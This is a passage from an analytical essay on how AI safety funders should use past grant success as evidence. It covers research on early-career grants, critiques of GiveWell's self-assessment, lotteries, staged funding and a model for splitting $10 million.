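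A larger study by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect across 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who won early-career funding, 26% went on to win later-career funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. The researchers estimated that the first grant caused about three points of the 11-point gap and attributed the rest to existing differences between applicants. Previous winners applied more often, but reviewers did not score them more highly. The comparison is rougher than the Dutch one because most of these programmes had no strict threshold. The study also counted only repeat applications to the same funder.

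*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that narrow losers who try again go on to outperform narrow winners. Traag and colleagues also re-examined this finding, and their results suggest that losers tend to reapply only if their work is going well. The finding therefore looks like another case of survivorship bias rather than evidence that rejection makes people stronger.

These studies support giving some weight to past grants, since most of the gap in the larger study reflected real differences. But they also show why a funder shouldn't count a grant as an achievement. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where winners later received more research income than losers but had much the same academic output. Women were an exception, with winners gaining more citations and influence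 than losers.

Nobody has measured the effect in AI safety. It could be stronger than in the Dutch programme, because one organisation provides more than half of the money and a rejected researcher may have no university post to fall back on. But AI companies hire safety researchers too, so a rejection needn't end a career. Funders could reduce the effect cheaply by telling promising applicants how close they came to getting a grant, and by judging people on what they produced with earlier grants instead of how many grants they won.

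### Growth as a track record

The same problem can arise for funders, when donors give them more money and they treat this as evidence of success. Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, made this criticism in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017). He compared effective altruism's institutions to a child who covers her own behaviour chart in stickers.

Hoffman noted that GiveWell measured its impact by visits to its website and by how much money donors gave on its advice. He thought its predictions about lives saved were reasonable but untested. GiveWell had directed more than $2 million to VillageReach, a health charity in Mozambique, and later found reasons to doubt its original conclusions, but it still counted the money as part of its impact. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, then used the trust GiveWell had earned to make more speculative grants that were harder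 to check. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly for influence and a seat on the board. Hoffman objected that each step relied on confidence from the step before, and that nobody had gone back to check the results. He did not accuse anyone of fraud, and he thought some of these decisions might be right.

One commenter replied that GiveWell had earned its trust by publishing its reasoning, which let readers judge its decisions. Hoffman answered that making work easy to audit is different from auditing it. The commenter conceded that they had never thought to ask whether GiveWell had done so. Another commenter suggested that concentrating decisions in one place might improve choices between causes.

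The most technical dispute was about mosquito nets. Hoffman criticised GiveWell for not closely analysing malaria rates in places where one of its top charities had distributed them. A commenter pointed out that randomised trials had already shown that nets work, and that local malaria rates change for many other reasons. This is a good defence of GiveWell, but AI safety funders can't use it because they have no randomised trials showing that their grants reduce the risk of catastrophe.

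Someone else asked whether a funder that moves to projects with higher expected value should think it has become more effective. Hoffman said it should, somewhat, but that it can't confirm this with its own estimates, because it might just have become more credulous. That seems right, and it applies whenever a funder describes a grant's expected value as though it were a result.

Coefficient Giving's record is now better than the one Hoffman described. Its 2025 letter opens by reporting that total giving rose by more than 50% and that money from donors other than its main funder more than doubled to over $200 million. But it also lists new housing laws and improvements in the lives of farm animals, which outsiders can check. The AI entry is the hardest to check because it mostly describes the growth of the field. The new donors' money would be independent evidence if they had investigated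 the grants themselves, but not if they gave because of the organisation's reputation.

### Is AI safety like poker?

In 2026 one writer on AI safety argued, more radically, that apparent success or failure in the field is weak evidence of how skilled someone is. The writer compared AI safety to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and luck far outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. AI safety should be even noisier, the writer thought, because humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once. The writer recommended a broad portfolio that includes strange bets, and patience with bets that seem to be going badly.

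The comparison with poker is a useful warning, but the numbers may not carry over. In the earlier example, where a skilled funder finds twice as many hits as an ordinary one, it took about 70 grants to tell them apart. One grant would then be as informative as about 1,400 hands of poker. Even in the example with much rarer hits, which needed 790 grants, one grant would be more informative than 120 hands. The main difficulty in judging funders is that they make so few grants.

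Skilled poker players have a small edge because most serious players have already mastered the basics. AI safety is a young field with no agreed basics, so people's skill may vary more. A poker coach who can see all the cards can also recognise a bad call without watching 100,000 hands. Similarly, a funder can learn a lot from reading why a grantmaker approved a project, whatever happened to it afterwards.

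Humanity gets only one final outcome, so a single hand of poker is a good comparison for judging who has reduced the risk of catastrophe. But many smaller results arrive sooner, and funders can see whether a method works on current models and whether an organisation keeps its staff. The comparison is therefore a poor one for judging who can run a research team.

Giving strange ideas extra money requires evidence that other people undervalue them, even if results are pure noise. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested a related idea. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference and compared ways of choosing which to accept if the conference had 10% more places. The papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile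 points higher in citations than papers with one unusually strong supporter, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

This is evidence against trusting a lone enthusiast, at least for typical results. It is weaker evidence about hits, because a paper that transforms the field ranks only slightly above one that just reaches the top 1% when results are measured in percentiles.

### Concentrating the money or spreading it

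The simplest policy is to give most of the money to past winners. It saves grantmakers' time, which matters when only 30 to 60 full-time staff choose most of the field's grants, and it works well if past differences mostly reflect skill. But a successful group's tenth million usually achieves less than its first, and people without a record never get the chance to build one. The policy can also fail without anyone noticing, because well-funded winners will nearly always produce something and nobody sees what the others would have done with the money.

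Bol and colleagues suggest spreading smaller grants across more scientists, especially in fields where equipment is cheap. Some evidence for this comes from American medical funding. When a stimulus law briefly provided extra money, one institute funded 165 projects that had scored below its usual cut-off, alongside 458 above it. The lower-scoring projects were shorter and cheaper, and there was no clear difference in citation impact per dollar, according to Wang's review. Lowering the cut-off did not obviously waste money, though this doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

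AI safety funders would soon have too few grantmakers, though. Dividing $1.8 billion into grants of $50,000 would mean 36,000 grants a year, or 600 to 1,200 for each grantmaker. With grants of $1 million, each would handle 30 to 60. Small grants can pay for one person to test an idea, but not for a team that needs a lot of computing power. A researcher with a six-month grant may also spend much of that time looking for the next one.

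### Funding in stages

A funder can avoid part of this choice by starting small and giving more to the projects that do well. MATS grew this way from its first $250,000. Coefficient Giving says it did the same with campaigners for more housing, giving them more money once they proved unexpectedly credible. In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky likewise suggested looking for ideas that had worked on a small scale but weren't ready for a large one.

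Suppose one in 20 student projects is promising, meaning it could become a major organisation, and a funder with $10 million can't tell which. If it gives five projects $2 million each, it will pick 0.25 promising ones on average. If it first gives 20 projects $100,000 each for a trial year, it will have $8 million left, enough to raise about four of them to $2 million. Suppose 80% of the promising projects look good after that year, but so do 20% of the others. If the funder then chooses from those that look good, it will pick about 0.73 promising ones on average, almost three times as many. But if the trial results are uninformative, it will pick about 0.21, slightly fewer than without the trial.

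Staging therefore works only as well as its early signals. It should suit training programmes, which produce results every few months, better than research that takes years to mature. Christiano's schedule for applying RLHF to language models was about 2.5 times too optimistic, so a funder that required results on time might have stopped a project that went on to succeed. Staff could instead predict which projects will deliver, but Prieto's analysis of Open Philanthropy's forecasts suggests they would learn less from this than from waiting for results.

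Researchers may also choose safe projects if they have to show progress every year. Wang writes that the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. Davis similarly argues that holding grantees to account has limited benefits under a hits-based approach. A good compromise might be to make the first grant small but long enough for an honest attempt, and to ask at renewal what the researcher learned as well as whether the plan worked.

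### Using several independent grantmakers

Good projects can also go unfunded because one grantmaker doesn't understand them. Suppose a grantmaker has a 40% chance of recognising a good but unusual project. If five grantmakers decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 92%. Manifund's regrantors make decisions in roughly this way.

The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If each of the five grantmakers has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41%. Independent grantmakers therefore need a way to object to one another's grants, or a rule that risky projects require a second opinion.

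Wang's results suggest that a lone supporter is no better than a lottery at finding work that gets cited, so averaging the grantmakers' scores would be better for ordinary grants. Individual discretion makes more sense for a small share of the budget, like the 10% in Karnofsky's rule. Discretion also costs more, because each grantmaker must investigate proposals separately. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger doubts that moving grantmaking staff onto a grantee's payroll saves much.

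Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. If five grantmakers ask the same expert for advice, they are in effect making one decision and lose most of their advantage over a single grantmaker. Many AI safety funders know the same people, and some get their own money from Coefficient Giving, so a donor should ask how often supposedly independent grantmakers have disagreed.

### Drawing lots

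Close funding decisions are already partly a lottery, because they depend on who reviews the application. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of the 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out with a different set of reviewers. Some funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, explicitly use a lottery, drawing at random from all the proposals above a minimum standard, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

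If a lottery includes every proposal that scores at least 60 points out of 100, one with 61 can win while one with 95 loses. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, largely avoided this problem in a fund for improving research culture. *The Luck of the Draw* explains that a committee sorted applications into gold, silver and bronze groups. The gold group got priority, and a computer program chose at random from the silver group. Such a lottery loses little if the committee can't rank the applications in the middle.

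Most of the evidence for lotteries concerns cost and fairness. A German funder drew lots before reviewers assessed the proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cost 68% less than conventional review, and reports that women led 23% more of the funded projects than under an earlier procedure. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery to the conventional approach. These benefits don't show that the funded research was better. Wang found that average review scores beat a lottery, but that lottery included all the rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check.

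*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a trial that would compare a lottery with a committee's choices in a British health programme, using the benefit to patients as the outcome. AI safety has no comparable measure. But a lottery would still let funders estimate the counterfactual impact of their grants fairly, by following winners and losers who differed only by chance. A funder that drew 20 winners from 40 near-equal applicants each year would have 80 people in each group after four years, enough to detect a large effect.

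Before holding a lottery, funders would have to say which applicants are nearly equal. The head of one advocacy group has complained that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety judge most governance proposals informally, without written criteria. Rough scores would be enough for a lottery, and would also help anyone checking later whether the funder's judgement had predicted anything.

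### Grants that do harm

Examining proposals carefully can be worthwhile even if nobody can predict hits, because some grants make things worse, and those may be easier to recognise. Suppose that out of 100 grants, two are hits worth 100 units each, two do 80 units of harm each, and the rest achieve nothing. The total is 40 units. If vetting prevents half of the harm, the total triples to 120 without the funder finding any more hits. If vetting also screens out 10% of the value of the hits, the total is still 100.

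Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible outcome of each grant as well as the best. This should catch some dangers, such as a clumsy political campaign or a plan to publish details that would help someone misuse AI. Vetting helps much less when specialists disagree about whether the work does good or harm, as they do with RLHF. Hoffman worried in 2017 that the grant to OpenAI might make it look more legitimate as a safety organisation. OpenAI later sped up AI progress a great deal, but nobody can say how much difference the grant made.

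A strong record of execution doesn't protect against a harmful plan and can increase the damage, because a capable team is more likely to carry the plan out and its reputation may persuade other funders to join in. Past winners' plans therefore need as much scrutiny as newcomers' plans, even if their ability to deliver needs less.

### Dividing $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million for ten applicants who all pass this kind of vetting. Two have past results three times the group's average, and the other eight have results half the average. Each person's output is their ability multiplied by the square root of their funding in millions of dollars, so extra money has diminishing returns, and four times as much money only doubles a person's output.

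The funder first shrinks each record toward the average. With a reliability of 0.33, the two past winners each have an expected ability of 1 + 0.33 × (3 − 1), or 1.67 times the average. The others each have an expected ability of 1 + 0.33 × (0.5 − 1), or 0.83 times the average. Under this model, the best split gives money in proportion to the square of expected ability. The winners' expected ability is about twice that of the others, so each winner should get about four times as much money as each of the others.

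| Reliability | A record about this reliable | Each of the two past winners | Each of the other eight | Winners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure luck | $1 million | $1 million | 20% |
| 0.05 | One grant, judged by whether it was a hit | $1.21 million | $0.95 million | 24% |
| 0.33 | Ten such grants | $2.5 million | $0.63 million | 50% |
| 0.5 | Five physics papers, judged by citations | $3.2 million | $0.45 million | 64% |
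| 0.8 | Twenty physics papers | $4.12 million | $0.22 million | 82% |
| 1 | No luck at all | $4.5 million | $0.13 million | 90% |

Even when records are perfectly reliable, the other eight should get some money, because their first dollars achieve more than the two winners' last dollars. Giving all the money to the winners is worse than dividing it equally unless reliability is above 0.62. At a reliability of 0.33, funding only the winners achieves 29% less than the best split, while dividing the money equally achieves 5% less.

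The funder doesn't need to know the reliability exactly. If it assumes 0.8 and the truth is 0.33, it loses about 6% of what it could have achieved, and it loses the same if it assumes 0.33 and the truth is 0.8. It can lose much more by going to extremes. If it divides the money equally when reliability is 0.8, it loses 22%.

How quickly returns diminish matters at least as much. If doubling a person's funding increases their output by 74% instead of 41%, the winners' share at a reliability of 0.33 rises from 50% to 89%. If output is proportional to funding, the winners should get everything whenever reliability is above zero. Before giving a famous researcher several times as much as anyone else, a funder should therefore ask what the last million would pay for. An organisation that turns away good applicants for lack of money can make a strong case for more, whereas someone who already has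 enough for the project probably can't, however good their record.
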